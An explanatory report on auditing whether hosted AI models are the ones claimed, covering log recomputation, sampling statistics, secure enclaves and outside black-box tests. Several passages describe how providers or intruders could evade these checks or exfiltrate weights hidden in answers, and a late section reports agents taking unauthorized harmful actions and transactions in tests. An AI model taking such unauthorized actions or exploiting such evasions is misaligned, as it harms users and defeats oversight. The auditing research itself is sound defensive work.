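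Rounding is harder to deal with, because the result depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Suppose the chip keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

A GPU splits a long sum among many small units and then adds their partial results. Because of rounding, the total can depend slightly on how the numbers are grouped, which varies with the type of chip, the software and the batch (the set of requests processed together). Batch size changes with demand, so the same question can produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. This usually doesn't change which token the software picks, but when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide between them, and the rest of the answer then builds on different text. Karvonen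 and colleagues cite a test by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which the software always took the top-scoring token. The model gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same input.

An auditor who insisted on identical text would therefore accuse honest providers. Researchers settled for approximate matches, much as the warhead inspectors accept any chi-squared score below 30. This allows a dishonest provider to blame rounding for differences it caused.

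### Replaying the provider's own tokens

Karvonen and colleagues designed a method called Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference", that keeps the permitted differences very small. The auditor feeds the trusted copy the recorded request together with the provider's recorded answer and gets the scores for every position. The scores at each position are based on the provider's text up to that point, so one odd token doesn't spoil the comparison for the rest. Reading a finished answer this way is also three to five times faster than writing it, because the chip can work on all positions in parallel.

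The auditor then repeats the random draw. Many serving programs add a random number to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. The software multiplies the random numbers by a setting called the temperature, so a higher temperature gives more varied answers. With the recorded seed, the auditor can recreate the random numbers and work out which token the trusted copy would have picked. Write ℓ for a token's score, g for its random number and T for the temperature. If the provider's token is t and the trusted copy's choice is r, the divergence is

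δ = (ℓ_r + T × g_r) − (ℓ_t + T × g_t).

The divergence, δ, is zero when the provider and the trusted copy chose the same token. Suppose that after "the cat sat" the trusted copy gives "on" a total of 5.2, "beside" 5.1 and "under" 1.7. If the provider's text has "beside", the divergence is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "under", the divergence is 3.5, which rounding rarely produces. The auditor caps extreme values so that no single token dominates, averages the divergences over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

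This works because the seed leaves the provider almost no choice of tokens. In the team's experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. A simpler test ignores the seed and measures only how likely the provider's tokens were according to the trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting the temperature of a degraded model until its average likelihood matched the expected value. Token-DiFR still detected the degraded model.

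### How well the replay detects a changed model

The team tested three models with public weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. In some runs they ran the model honestly but used different chips or split it across four chips. In others they made a change that matters, such as quantizing the weights from 16 bits to 4.

They report the results as AUC, short for "area under the curve". If an auditor takes one batch of tokens from an honest provider and one from a cheating provider, AUC is the probability that the cheating batch has the higher divergence score. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the scores separate the two perfectly. The team also calculated a stricter version that counts only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1%. These are the figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three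 models, with the honest runs spread over two types of chip:

| What the provider changed | AUC, 300 tokens | Strict AUC, 300 tokens | AUC, 10,000 tokens | Strict AUC, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 0.9993 | 0.9768 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Model's working memory stored in 8 bits | 0.9218 | 0.5866 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5561 | 0.4977 | 0.7688 | 0.4975 |
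| Wrong seed | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

A sample of 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text, is enough to separate the 4-bit model from the original with an AUC above 0.999, although an auditor who must avoid false alarms should use about 1,000. The team drew these tokens at random from many answers, so the result applies to a provider that serves every answer from a quantized model. It does not show that an auditor can judge a single 300-token answer with the same confidence.

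The small change in temperature was almost undetectable in this setting, but the team could detect it from a few thousand tokens when the provider and the auditor used the same chips and software. The results also depend on which runs the auditor counts as honest. One widely used program, run with the correct Qwen3-30B-A3B weights, diverged from the reference about as much as the version with 8-bit working memory, and the team left that program out of the honest group. An auditor would have to make the same kind of decision and defend it to the provider.

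Providers would also have to disclose how they pick tokens. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a smaller model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. They expect their approach to work with it if the provider also records how it arrived at each token.

### Comparing the numbers inside the model

Even a noticeably worse model picks the same token as the audited model most of the time, and a matching token doesn't help the auditor tell the two apart. Token-DiFR therefore needs hundreds of tokens. Activation-DiFR, from the same team, compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates before it scores possible next tokens. These numbers differ slightly whenever the weights differ, even if the software then picks the same token.

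Large models produce thousands of activations per token, too many for the provider to send. Instead, the provider and the auditor use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix, and the provider multiplies the activations by it to get a fingerprint of, say, eight numbers. The matrix roughly preserves distances, so activations that are far apart have fingerprints that are far apart. The auditor runs the recorded text through the trusted copy, compresses its activations in the same way and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. For the 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC was 0.9997 with two tokens, and even the strict AUC was 1.0000 with four.

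The fingerprints show that somebody ran the right model over the text, but not that the right model wrote it. A provider could write an answer with a cheaper model, then run the audited model over it and submit perfect fingerprints. Running the audited model removes most of the saving, but not all of it, because reading a text costs less than writing it. Token-DiFR closes this gap by checking the choice of each token, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the auditor needs the highest confidence.

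### A log and a separate machine

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe the wider system such checks would need. They were worried that an intruder who controls a provider's serving machines could steal the weights by hiding pieces of them in the wording of ordinary answers. Rerunning the answers would reveal the altered wording.

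In one design, a gateway logs every request, answer and seed, along with the exact versions of the model and the code. A separate verification server reruns a random subset of the requests, and the security team investigates large discrepancies. The design works only if nobody can alter the log and every outgoing answer belongs to a logged request. The choice of which requests to rerun must also stay secret, because an intruder who could predict it would tamper only with the other answers.

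The verification server does not have to keep up with user traffic, so it can be slow, simple and almost cut off from the network. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that once the seed is fixed, rounding makes the choice of token uncertain at only about 2% of positions. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity to carry hidden data. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

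They assume the gateway is honest, which makes sense when a provider is defending itself against an intruder, but an auditor who suspects the provider cannot assume this.

### Repeating an answer bit for bit

Warhead inspectors can never remove the randomness of radioactive decay from their measurements, but a chip's rounding follows fixed rules, so in principle somebody who knew all the rules and conditions could repeat it exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that this works in practice for common AI software. Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, focuses on covert adversaries, who cheat only where they expect not to be caught, such as a government that has signed a treaty limiting AI development.

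Cankaya rented NVIDIA chips from two companies and ran unmodified serving software, mostly on texts of about 10,000 tokens. When the conditions stayed the same, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on two different chips of the same type. Changing the number of requests in a batch generally changed the result for a given request, but changing the text of the other requests never did. This helps protect privacy, because the auditor may need to know how many other users' requests were in the batch but doesn't need to read them.

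The exception was code that lets parallel units add their partial results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. Cankaya found it only in certain code for models whose weights are stored as small integers. For one such model, Qwen3-8B, using other standard code made the runs repeatable again.

For everything else, the provider has to record five facts:

1. the type of chip;
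2. the exact weights, in the quantized form that the provider serves;
3. how the provider splits the model across chips;
4. the versions of all the software, including any custom code;
5. the batch size at every step of the calculation.

The first four rarely change. The batch size adds one whole number per step, but a server that reads new requests and writes answers in the same step must also record each request's length and stage. The auditor still needs the seed and the temperature to repeat the choice of tokens. The provider can store a hash of one set of activations instead of all of them, because activations taken at the end of a long text depend on nearly all the earlier calculations.

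An auditor with the same type of chip can then rerun the answer and require an exact match. For auditors without one, Cankaya built an emulator, a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces how four types of NVIDIA chip round every result. Building it required modeling how many digits each chip keeps when it adds, measuring the output of some built-in functions for every possible input, and cataloging which code NVIDIA's software library selects for each size of calculation. Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. In one attention block, a component found in each of the model's 36 layers, the emulator exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values for a 4,000-token text. It also matched a complete pass through the model.

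This is strong evidence that the rounding is predictable, but the emulator has covered only one small model. Qwen3-4B is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token, while most of the largest models use only some of them for each token. Cankaya reran several models of the second kind on real chips and got identical results. Cankaya also argues from their code that the emulator could handle them, but has not built that version. On the H100 chip, NVIDIA's library sometimes uses proprietary code for texts under about 250 tokens, and the emulator can't yet reproduce that code. The experiments also provide no direct evidence about chips from AMD or Google.

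An auditor who only wants to know which model answered may not need this precision. Cankaya also compared results across two types of chip without the emulator. Switching between two 4-bit formats of the same model changed the results about 27 times as much as switching chips did, so the auditor could detect it easily, but could not distinguish a change in batch size from the difference between the chips. Exact repetition gives the auditor a pass or fail with no threshold to negotiate, and the provider cannot hide changes within a tolerance.

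### How many answers to rerun

Suppose a fraction p of the provider's records is false, and the auditor picks k records at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − p of landing on an honest record. The probability that all k picks do so is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In Cankaya's example, the provider falsifies 0.1% of its records and the auditor reruns 3,200. The probability of missing every false record is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the auditor has about a 96% chance of catching the provider. If the provider falsifies 10% of its records, rerunning 29 is enough for a 95% chance. If it has replaced the model everywhere, rerunning one is enough.

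The formula does not include the total number of records. As long as that total is much larger than the sample, an auditor needs the same 3,200 randomly chosen records whether the provider answers a million requests a day or a billion. The best argument for spot checks is that the work of auditing doesn't grow with the provider's business.

The formula assumes the auditor recognizes every false record it picks. This is reasonable for exact repetition and close to true for Activation-DiFR. But with Token-DiFR, a short answer from a slightly different model may look honest. If the auditor recognizes only half of the false records, the 96% falls to about 80%. Combining the scores of many answers helps catch a provider that cheats everywhere, but dilutes the evidence against one that cheats rarely. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that no single way of combining scores is best, because the auditor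 does not know whether a cheater will target one user, one machine or a few tokens in every answer.

At the warhead machine's false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, an auditor who made 3,200 separate checks would also expect about three false alarms from an honest provider. Checking for an exact match produces none, as long as the provider's records are accurate.

The picks also have to be independent, and Cankaya's example overstates the chance of detection because its 3,200 answers come from 50 batches of 64. This makes little difference if the false records are scattered evenly over all batches. But a chip runs every request in a batch through the same weights, so a provider that swaps models swaps whole batches. The auditor then has only 50 independent picks, and the probability of catching a provider that swaps 0.1% of its batches is about 5%. Taking the 3,200 answers from 3,200 different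 batches would fix this.

### What the checking costs

Cankaya assumes a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and an average request and answer totaling 6,000 tokens. A model performs roughly two operations per weight per token, so rerunning 3,200 answers takes about 3.8 billion billion operations. Three high-end server processors could do this in a day. Cankaya estimates that emulating the rounding takes at least ten times as much computing, which raises the number of processors to about 30 or more. The sample is about one hundred-thousandth of the daily computing behind OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI providers.

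Longer texts and larger samples require more processors. Cankaya's high estimate, for 32,000 answers of 100,000 tokens each, is 275 processors before the factor of ten for emulation. That figure fits processors running at full capacity, but at the 60% load Cankaya assumes, it should be about 460. With emulation, the high estimate is therefore several thousand processors, more than Cankaya's general conclusion of "tens to hundreds".

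Taking each answer from a different batch can also increase the computation needed. To repeat a batch exactly on a real chip, the auditor has to fill it again, which multiplies the work by up to 64. An auditor who accepts an approximate match through Activation-DiFR can rerun each answer alone and avoid the extra work. That seems the better choice for catching a swapped model.

Both options take much less computation than cryptographic proofs. Rerunning one answer in a thousand adds about 0.1% to the total computation, or less if the auditor only replays the text, compared with about 5% for proving it. Providers can also make their runs repeatable regardless of batch size. Cankaya reports that doing this reduced Thinking Machines Lab's serving speed by about 20%, while DeepSeek claims only a small loss for its V4 model.

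### Where to keep the trusted copy

All these methods need the weights, so anybody can audit a model whose weights are public. Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the top-scoring token and the seed doesn't matter. Groq's answers were close to the original model's, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit version the company advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format, which probably explains much of their difference, so a large difference does not by itself prove that a company is serving a worse model. A dishonest company could also pass the check by serving the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

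A provider with a secret model won't want to send the weights to an outside auditor. The auditor could instead supply and seal a machine in the provider's building to hold the trusted copy, with a narrow network connection used only for records and verdicts. A third party that both sides trust could run such a machine too. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest running the verification server in a trusted execution environment.

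*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that checks a model one piece at a time because large models don't fit in most enclaves. It is for customers who pay a company to run a secret model, or to train it further on their data. AFTUNE divides the model's layers into blocks. While the model answers, the provider records the values passed between blocks and sends hashes of them to the customer. The customer later picks a block at random. An enclave on the provider's side loads only that block's weights, confirms the hashes, repeats the calculation and returns only the verdict. Each block's output is the next block's input, so the checks link up from the question to the answer. If the provider used an entirely different model, almost any block should reveal it.

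Customers still have to trust the enclaves, even though the provider can open its own machines. But the enclaves now do only the checking, so an auditor would have to guard a handful of machines instead of an entire data center.

AFTUNE compares values within a tolerance, and Jin and colleagues found that this tolerance can be too wide. In the 16-bit format that companies commonly use to run models, rounding differences between honest runs were often as large as the small changes an attacker would need to make to alter an answer. They recommend checking answers with 32-bit numbers, which reduce the rounding differences by a factor of 1,000 or more but take twice the memory. They also doubt that a provider could calculate such an attack in the time a user is willing to wait. Repeating the computation exactly would remove the problem without changing the number format, provided the checking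 machine can reproduce the chip's rounding.

### Answers that are missing from the log

An auditor can only sample the records that the provider hands over. A dishonest provider could leave out the answers that came from another model, or log a correct answer and send the user a different one.

Customers can make it riskier for the provider to omit or alter records in the log. If the provider has to give customers a signed hash of the recorded exchange with each answer, as AFTUNE does with the values between blocks, a customer can pass the hash to the auditor, who checks whether the log contains the same record. This covers only customers who take part, but the provider does not know in advance who they will be.

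The provider also has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the auditor will pick. Jin and colleagues recommend that customers start checking only after all the hashes are in. Otherwise, the provider can watch when the enclave is busy, guess how often the customer checks and adjust its cheating. A provider could still run copies of a model in a data center that keeps no log, and no amount of sampling would detect them.

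## The case for testing the served model from outside

A provider can leave answers out of a log, but it still has to send answers to its customers. An auditor who signs up as an ordinary customer can collect those answers without asking for logs, seeds or access to any machine, and check whether they look like the audited model's.

The best argument for outside tests is that they examine what people receive. A weight hash identifies a file and recomputation checks a record, but the provider's hidden instructions, filters and settings also affect the text a customer sees. Outside tests need no permission, so a journalist or a foreign regulator can run one. They are also cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an audit of 250 requests costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, depending on the model.

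Of the three methods, outside testing is the closest to the radiation template. An outside test compares two sets of counts of words or choices. Like the warhead machine, it passes an item if the counts are close enough, without identifying any of the item's parts. A different object that produced the same counts would also pass either test.

### Comparing two samples of answers

The auditor compares a set of answers from the reference model with a set from the served model to test whether both could have come from the same source. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Individual answers can differ as long as the overall patterns match.

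Miao and colleagues get a clear pattern by asking a model to pick a number, letter or color at random. Models pick some options more often than others, and which options they pick most often differs from model to model. Suppose each model picks a color 100 times. The reference model picks blue 60 times, green 30 and red 10, while the served model picks blue 40 times, green 40 and red 20.

If both sets came from one model, the best estimate of its habits would be the combined total of 100 blue, 70 green and 30 red. Each set should then contain about 50 blue, 35 green and 15 red. The auditor compares the actual and expected counts with chi-squared, as in the warhead check:

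χ² = 2 × (10²/50 + 5²/35 + 5²/15) ≈ 8.8.

Chance alone would produce a score at least this high about 1.3% of the time (the p-value). If the auditor flags every score above 5.99, an honest provider will fail 5% of the time (the false alarm rate), and this provider would fail. Raising the threshold to 9.21 lowers the false alarm rate to 1%, and this provider would pass.

Power is the probability that a test flags a provider that has swapped the model. It rises with the number of answers, the difference between the models and the share of requests that go to the substitute. A stricter threshold lowers it. A test that never flags anyone has no false alarms, so any report of a low false alarm rate also needs to give the test's power.

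The full test by Miao and colleagues uses five questions, each asked 50 times. It combines the five p-values so that one very small value counts heavily, since a substitute may differ on only one or two questions. The team tried all 240 ways of serving one of 16 models in place of another. For the four claimed models whose results they break down by audit size, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses the same kind of habit and needs only one token per answer.

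### Ranking each answer among a hundred others

Asking one odd question 50 times makes an audit easy to notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that sends ordinary questions, each only once. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model to run it.

The auditor takes 100 prompts from a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT and sends each to the provider. The trusted copy answers every prompt 100 times. The auditor then uses the copy to score all the answers. At each position, the copy ranks the whole vocabulary from the most likely next token to the least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. An answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero, and unlikely tokens raise the score.

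Next, the auditor ranks the provider's answer to each prompt among the copy's 100 answers. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its rank value is 0.37. When the provider runs the same model, its answer comes from the same source as the copy's and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so the 100 rank values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model tends to use tokens that the trusted copy rates as unlikely, which pushes the values toward 1.

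The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the values are from an even spread. With the n rank values sorted from lowest to highest as r₁ to rₙ, the statistic is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

With four prompts, evenly spaced rank values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Rank values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a score of 0.02, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a substitute model, and averaged their test's power, the probability that it flags a provider, over that range. A test that flagged 5% of providers at random would score 0.05. Their test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when the provider had added hidden instructions that switch off a model's safety behavior, and between 0.39 and 0.64 for models quantized to 4 bits. For two of the three models quantized to 8 bits, it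 scored 0.05, the same as random flagging.

The team also tried the rank-based test on commercial services, one of which always dropped the space at the start of an answer. Model Equality Testing, an older test that compares answers character by character, flagged this service every time, but only 21% of the time after the team restored the space. The rank-based test flagged it 19% of the time with the space still missing.

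### Finding the few answers that don't fit

A provider could send just one request in ten to a cheaper model. But even honest providers choose their own temperature, repetition penalties and system prompts, and often don't publish them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) tries to distinguish occasional swaps from changes in settings. The idea is that a change in settings shifts all the answers slightly, while an occasional swap leaves most answers alone and makes a few look strange.

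They begin with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to a token. Suppose the model gives "on" a 90% chance and "beside" a 10% chance. The surprisal is 0.11 for "on" and 2.30 for "beside", and the average for text the model writes itself is 0.33. For each answer, the auditor adds up the differences between actual and expected surprisal and divides by the typical size of that sum:

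z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²),

where s is a token's surprisal, H its expected value and σ² its variance. If an answer had 30 positions like this one, the model would write "beside" about three times. An answer with eight would have a z of about 3.04.

The auditor doesn't know the provider's temperature, so they use the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's z scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that the provider's settings cause. The auditor then counts the answers whose z score is still above 3. To set the threshold, the team ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 sets of plausible honest settings, simulated audits for each, and chose a count that no more than 5% of audits exceeded under any set. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold allowed 7 such answers in 200.

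Mei and colleagues tested 26 services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B through OpenRouter and appeared honest. With 200 requests per audit, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. When the team replaced 10% of answers with real answers from a substitute model, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and request type, with a median of 0.99. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. When the team adapted the rank-based test to allow for the same honest settings, it had no power against 10% substitution on short answers.

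These are good results for a hard version of the problem, but the team had to judge the services' honesty from what they advertised and from a short check of whether they obeyed the temperature setting. If one of the 26 was cheating, its low alarm rate would mean the test had missed it. The test did worst when the substitute was an older release of the same model. When the audit used long answers from the developer's own platform, the power to detect Qwen3.6-27B standing in for Qwen3.8-27B never exceeded 0.07, even with a quarter of the answers swapped.

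### Reading tool choices instead of prose

Many customers now use models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a calendar or an email program. The provider may return only the tool call, with no prose to analyze. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) therefore tests which tool a model picks when several would do the job equally well.

In one of the audit's 20 scenarios, the model has to schedule a team meeting for Thursday at 2pm using one of four tools with different names and identical descriptions. The auditor sends the request 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools, and records how often the model chooses each one. Responses with no tool call or a garbled one also count as choices. A full audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar.

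The auditor calculates these shares for the reference model and the served model and adds up the squared differences between them. To find out how large a sum chance could produce, the auditor pools the answers for each scenario, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the sum, repeating this 1,000 times. If the models are the same, the real split should look like any random one. The auditor flags the provider if the real sum is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

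Wang and colleagues compared all 630 pairs of 36 models with public weights. AgentProv flagged every pair and never flagged a model compared with itself. Model Equality Testing did equally well, and the rank-based test also flagged every pair but raised two false alarms. This experiment therefore does not show that tool choices are better evidence than prose.

The evidence for using tool choices comes from a smaller experiment, in which the team left the weights of five models unchanged and added three kinds of hidden instruction, one of them a single blank space. AgentProv raised 1 false alarm in 15 trials, compared with 10 for Model Equality Testing and 8 for the rank-based test. The gap is wide, though 15 trials is a small sample. Longer instructions that prescribe how an agent should call tools can still cause false alarms, and did so for two of six models.

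AgentProv is less sensitive to partial swaps than API-TAIL. When GPT-4o-mini was substituted for GPT-4o, AgentProv no longer flagged the provider once half of the requests went to GPT-4o.

### Where the reference answers come from

Anybody can produce reference answers for a model with public weights. For a closed model, researchers usually collect them from the developer's official service. That works for checking a reseller, but not for checking whether the developer still serves the model that passed the audit, because then the official service is the one being tested.

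The auditor therefore has to collect the reference answers during the audit, while the model is available, and store them as the template. What the auditor has to store, or keep access to, depends on the test.

| Test | Requests to the provider | What the auditor compares them with |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | 5,000 stored answers |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000 stored answers |
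| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 answers from a copy of the model |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | Probabilities calculated with a copy of the model |

Once the auditor has stored the answers, the first two tests need no further access to the model. The other two can use fresh prompts only if somebody keeps a trusted copy, which recomputation also requires. Even then, the provider would not have to hand over any logs.

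The secrecy problem is the reverse of the one with warheads. Stored answers reveal little that a customer couldn't find out, but the auditor has to hide the questions from the provider, which could otherwise recognize them and send them to the audited model.

### A mark hidden in the reasoning summary

If the provider cooperates, the auditor can go further and plant a signal. Some services hide a model's full reasoning and show customers a short summary of it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, watermark that summary with a statistical pattern that readers don't notice.

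The auditor assigns each model a secret list of about 30% of its vocabulary and trains a small set of extra weights that makes the model use listed tokens more often. The provider switches these weights on only to write summaries, so the answers barely change. Later, the auditor counts the listed tokens in a summary and compares the count with the usual number for that model.

With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the test detected on average 99.9% of substitutions on math questions, 97.5% on general ones and 100% on programming. The experiment used four small models, each with at most 7 billion weights. Rewriting the summaries lowered the average on math to 79%. In the hardest case, a substitute trained to imitate the watermark went undetected 63% of the time.

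The method requires the provider to take part, so it loses the main advantage of outside tests. It also checks only the summary, so a provider could generate the summary with the audited model and the answer with a cheaper one.

### Honest providers change their settings

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) present the most damaging evidence against outside tests in *CertClaim*. They ran Qwen3.5-27B as a coding agent in nine configurations an honest provider might use, such as with step-by-step reasoning on or off, and applied six published tests. Every test raised false alarms in at least one configuration. The rank-based test flagged the service every time reasoning was off.

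Lu and colleagues also found that, across all their experiments, AgentProv flagged 20% of honest services even in the default configuration. This contradicts the results of Wang and colleagues. Lu and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description, so the error may be in their version, but they suspect that the method's threshold allows too little for variation between sessions.

Collecting more answers makes the problem worse. Suppose an honest provider adds an instruction that shifts the served model's color answers from the reference pattern to 54% blue, 33% green and 13% red. With 100 answers on each side, the score is 0.85 and the provider passes easily. With 1,000 on each side, it is 8.5 and the provider fails. The larger audit correctly detects a difference, but in the settings rather than the model. In experiments with models that have public weights, Lu and colleagues compared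 services against only the default configuration, and the false alarm rate rose from 24% to 37% as the audit grew fourfold.

The proposed remedy is to list the permitted configurations in advance, collect reference answers under each, and flag the provider only if no single configuration fits all the evidence. Otherwise a substitute could pass by matching one configuration in its tool use and another in its wording. On Qwen3.5-27B, this method cut the false alarm rate from 69% to 1.4% with the same evidence. The full method kept false alarms statistically consistent with its 5% limit in all 18 experimental settings, with an average AUC of 0.992.

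This answers most of the objection but gives up some independence. Lu and colleagues compiled their lists from public documentation, but an auditor won't find a provider's private instructions there. One service openly adds its own instructions, and Mei and colleagues' test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. For such a provider, the auditor has to learn the instructions and collect reference answers with them in place.

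### Changes too small to detect

Outside tests tell different models apart much better than they tell apart near copies of the same model, just as the trials at Pantex could distinguish weapon types but struggled with individual weapons. The rank-based test mostly missed 8-bit versions, and AgentProv missed both 8-bit versions Wang and colleagues tried. Token-DiFR could detect a 4-bit version using the provider's seed. An outside tester doesn't have the seed, so they have to find the same small change among the normal variation in answers.

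Some small changes to a model's weights matter a great deal, such as one that removes its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Lu and colleagues compared an agent's behavior under settings an honest provider might use with its behavior after that change and two others to the weights. Three of the honest settings moved the agent's behavior further from the default than any of the weight changes did, so a tolerance wide enough to accept the honest settings missed all three altered models. CertClaim caught them by adding tests that are more sensitive to the weights, including one that needs the weights to be public, but it still missed some blends of a model with its predecessor.

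A supporter can reply that a change nobody can detect in the answers will rarely affect customers. This argument is reasonable for an 8-bit copy of the model that saves the provider some memory, but much weaker for a backdoor, because an auditor who sends ordinary questions is unlikely to trigger it.

Wang and colleagues warn that a flag shows a difference in behavior, which may come from the provider's settings rather than a swapped model. The flag still gives an auditor a specific reason to ask for logs or a recomputation, much as Glaser and colleagues planned to follow their quick gamma-ray check with closer measurements of a few warheads.

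## What has to match for two models to count as the same

A provider might keep the audited weights but turn off step-by-step reasoning. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the rank-based test flagged this change every time, and they counted the flags as false alarms. An auditor who had measured how well the model solves hard problems with reasoning on might consider the flags correct.

Supporters of weight hashes count a deployed model as the audited one only if the weights are identical. People who test models from the outside accept any model that behaves like the audited one within an agreed margin. Others want the whole system to match, including the instructions, filters and tools around the weights.

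### Tolerance in warheads and in files

Warhead inspectors have to allow for differences in manufacture and age. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, and americium emits its own gamma rays, so a genuine warhead's spectrum slowly drifts away from an old template.

The threshold in Glaser and colleagues' machine allows for little beyond random variation in the counts. Suppose a bin in the template holds 100,000 counts. If aging raises a genuine warhead's count in that bin by 2%, the extra 2,000 counts add 2,000² / 100,000 = 40 to the chi-squared score, and the warhead fails because the limit is 30. The parties could raise the limit, but that would also make it easier for a hoax to pass. They could instead make a new template every few years, but they would have to establish each time that the new reference item is genuine.

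Two files of weights have the same hash only if the files are identical. Every 16-bit number has an exact 32-bit equivalent, so a provider can convert the weights from 16-bit to 32-bit without changing any values, but the hash will be completely different. If the provider instead leaves the file alone and deletes the filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, the hash will still match.

Auditors can relax the file check by approving several hashes, or by using a signed statement that links a converted copy to the original, as in *Attestable Audits*. They must then decide which conversions are harmless. Solberg's whole-number version of a model nearly matches the original's exam scores but doesn't always rank the same next token highest. Whether the two count as the same model depends on whether the auditor cares about exam scores or exact wording.

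### Weights, behavior or the whole system

The best argument for requiring identical weights is that auditors try thousands of prompts, while users send billions. If the weights, software, settings and input are all the same, the deployed model will behave the same as the audited one on prompts the auditors never tried, including any that trigger a backdoor. Comparing answers can't establish this. If an altered model behaves differently on one prompt in 10,000, an auditor who compares answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts has only about a 10% chance of sending even one that reveals the difference. The weights are also what a thief would steal, and they largely determine what a model can do once someone gets around its filters.

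The argument for using similar behavior as the standard is that providers change chips, number formats and serving software for ordinary reasons, and an audit that lapsed with every such change would seldom be in force.

Warhead inspectors can use a single agreed margin, but nobody has found one that works as well for a model's behavior. Some of the legitimate settings that Lu and colleagues tried changed an agent's behavior more than removing its refusals did, so no margin on that measure could accept those settings and reject the model without refusals. An auditor can add more sensitive tests, but then has to justify the choice of tests as well as the margin.

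Supporters of matching the whole system can point to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports how often OpenAI's models did something harmful that the user had not authorized while working as agents in realistic office software. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 18.8% of tests. When OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%, and the rate for unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The tests were deliberately difficult, so these rates are not typical of ordinary use, but the improvement came from written instructions, which a hash of the model's weights does not cover.

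The same policy made little difference to GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was 3.4% without it and 3.0% with it. The effect of the instructions depends on the model's weights, so an auditor can't decide in advance which parts matter.

Matching the whole system is difficult because a provider runs many versions of it at once. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and it has separate protections for users under 18. It monitors Astra for harmful actions that the user did not request, but not in one of the interfaces that software developers use. Two customers who choose the same model on the same day can therefore get different systems. An auditor who sends hundreds of hacking requests from an ordinary account might get the stricter version and report that the model is safer than it is for other customers.

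### Which check would notice which change

An answer can depend on adapters, the system prompt and routing as well as the main weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a provider adds to adjust a model's behavior. The system prompt gives the model standing instructions before a user's request. Routing sends some requests to a different model. The table assumes that the weight hash covers only the main weight files, that "full attestation" means an enclave that measures both its software and its weights, and that the auditor who recomputes answers has an accurate log.

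| What the provider changes | Weight hash | Full attestation | Recomputation | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes for 4 bits, rarely for 8 |
| Adapter in a separate file | No | Yes, if the enclave can load only approved files | Yes, if its effect is large enough | Only if it changes ordinary answers |
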